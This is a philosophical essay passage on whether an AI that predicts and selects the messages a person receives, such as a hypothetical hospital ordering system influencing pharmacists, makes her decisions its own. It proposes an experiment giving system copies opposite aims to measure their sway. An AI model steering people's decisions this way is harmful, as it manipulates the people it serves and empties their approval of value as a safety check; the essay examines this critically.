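*Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* argues that predicting a decision, even perfectly, does not change who makes it. The post compares a superintelligence that models you to a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions. The compiled version may run much faster, but what it does still depends on what the programmer wrote. If somebody showed you a proof of what you were about to do, you could ignore it and do something else, which would make the proof wrong.

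Commenters object that an AI would not need to show anyone a proof. If it can predict how a person will respond to each message, and it controls which message she gets, it can choose the one that leads to the decision it wants. One commenter compares this to boiling a kettle, which people can do reliably without directing each bit of water. The author answers that after overpowering manipulation the original person would no longer be present, so the decision would not be hers. This preserves the principle that a person's decisions are her own, but it does not help someone whom the manipulation has replaced.

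The reply works well against a forecaster, who changes nothing, but only partly against an adviser. The pharmacist's own values and habits explain why she approves after one sentence and refuses after another, so in that sense both answers come from her. But the adviser chooses which answer she gives by choosing which sentence she hears.

### Whether the AI could have secured the opposite choice

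In practice, much depends on whether the AI could have got the opposite answer just as easily. Similarly, in Marcela Herdova's account, which De Marco and Cyr discuss, one sign that a person is another's tool is that they would have done something else if the controller had wanted it. De Marco and Cyr note that this is also true of the man in Frankfurt's example, even though the neuroscientist never intervenes. So the AI must also have actually used its influence.

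A hospital could test how much its AI ordering system sways pharmacists by giving copies of the system opposite aims and having them present practice proposals to comparable groups of pharmacists. Suppose 95 of 100 pharmacists approve when the system aims for approval, and 90 of 100 still approve when it aims for refusal. The merits of the proposal or the pharmacists' own leanings must then explain nearly all of the approvals. Someone who accepts Pereboom's argument may still deny that the pharmacists deserve praise or blame, but would say the same of people who had no advice from an AI.

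If approvals instead fall from 95 to 5, the views give different answers. Fischer and Ravizza's account could still hold each pharmacist responsible, because she weighed what she saw. Deery and Nahmias's account would probably identify the system as the source of her decision. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, the answer would depend on whether she could easily have noticed how the system influenced her. But whichever account is right, the hospital would learn from her signature which decision the system was promoting and almost nothing about whether the proposal was safe.
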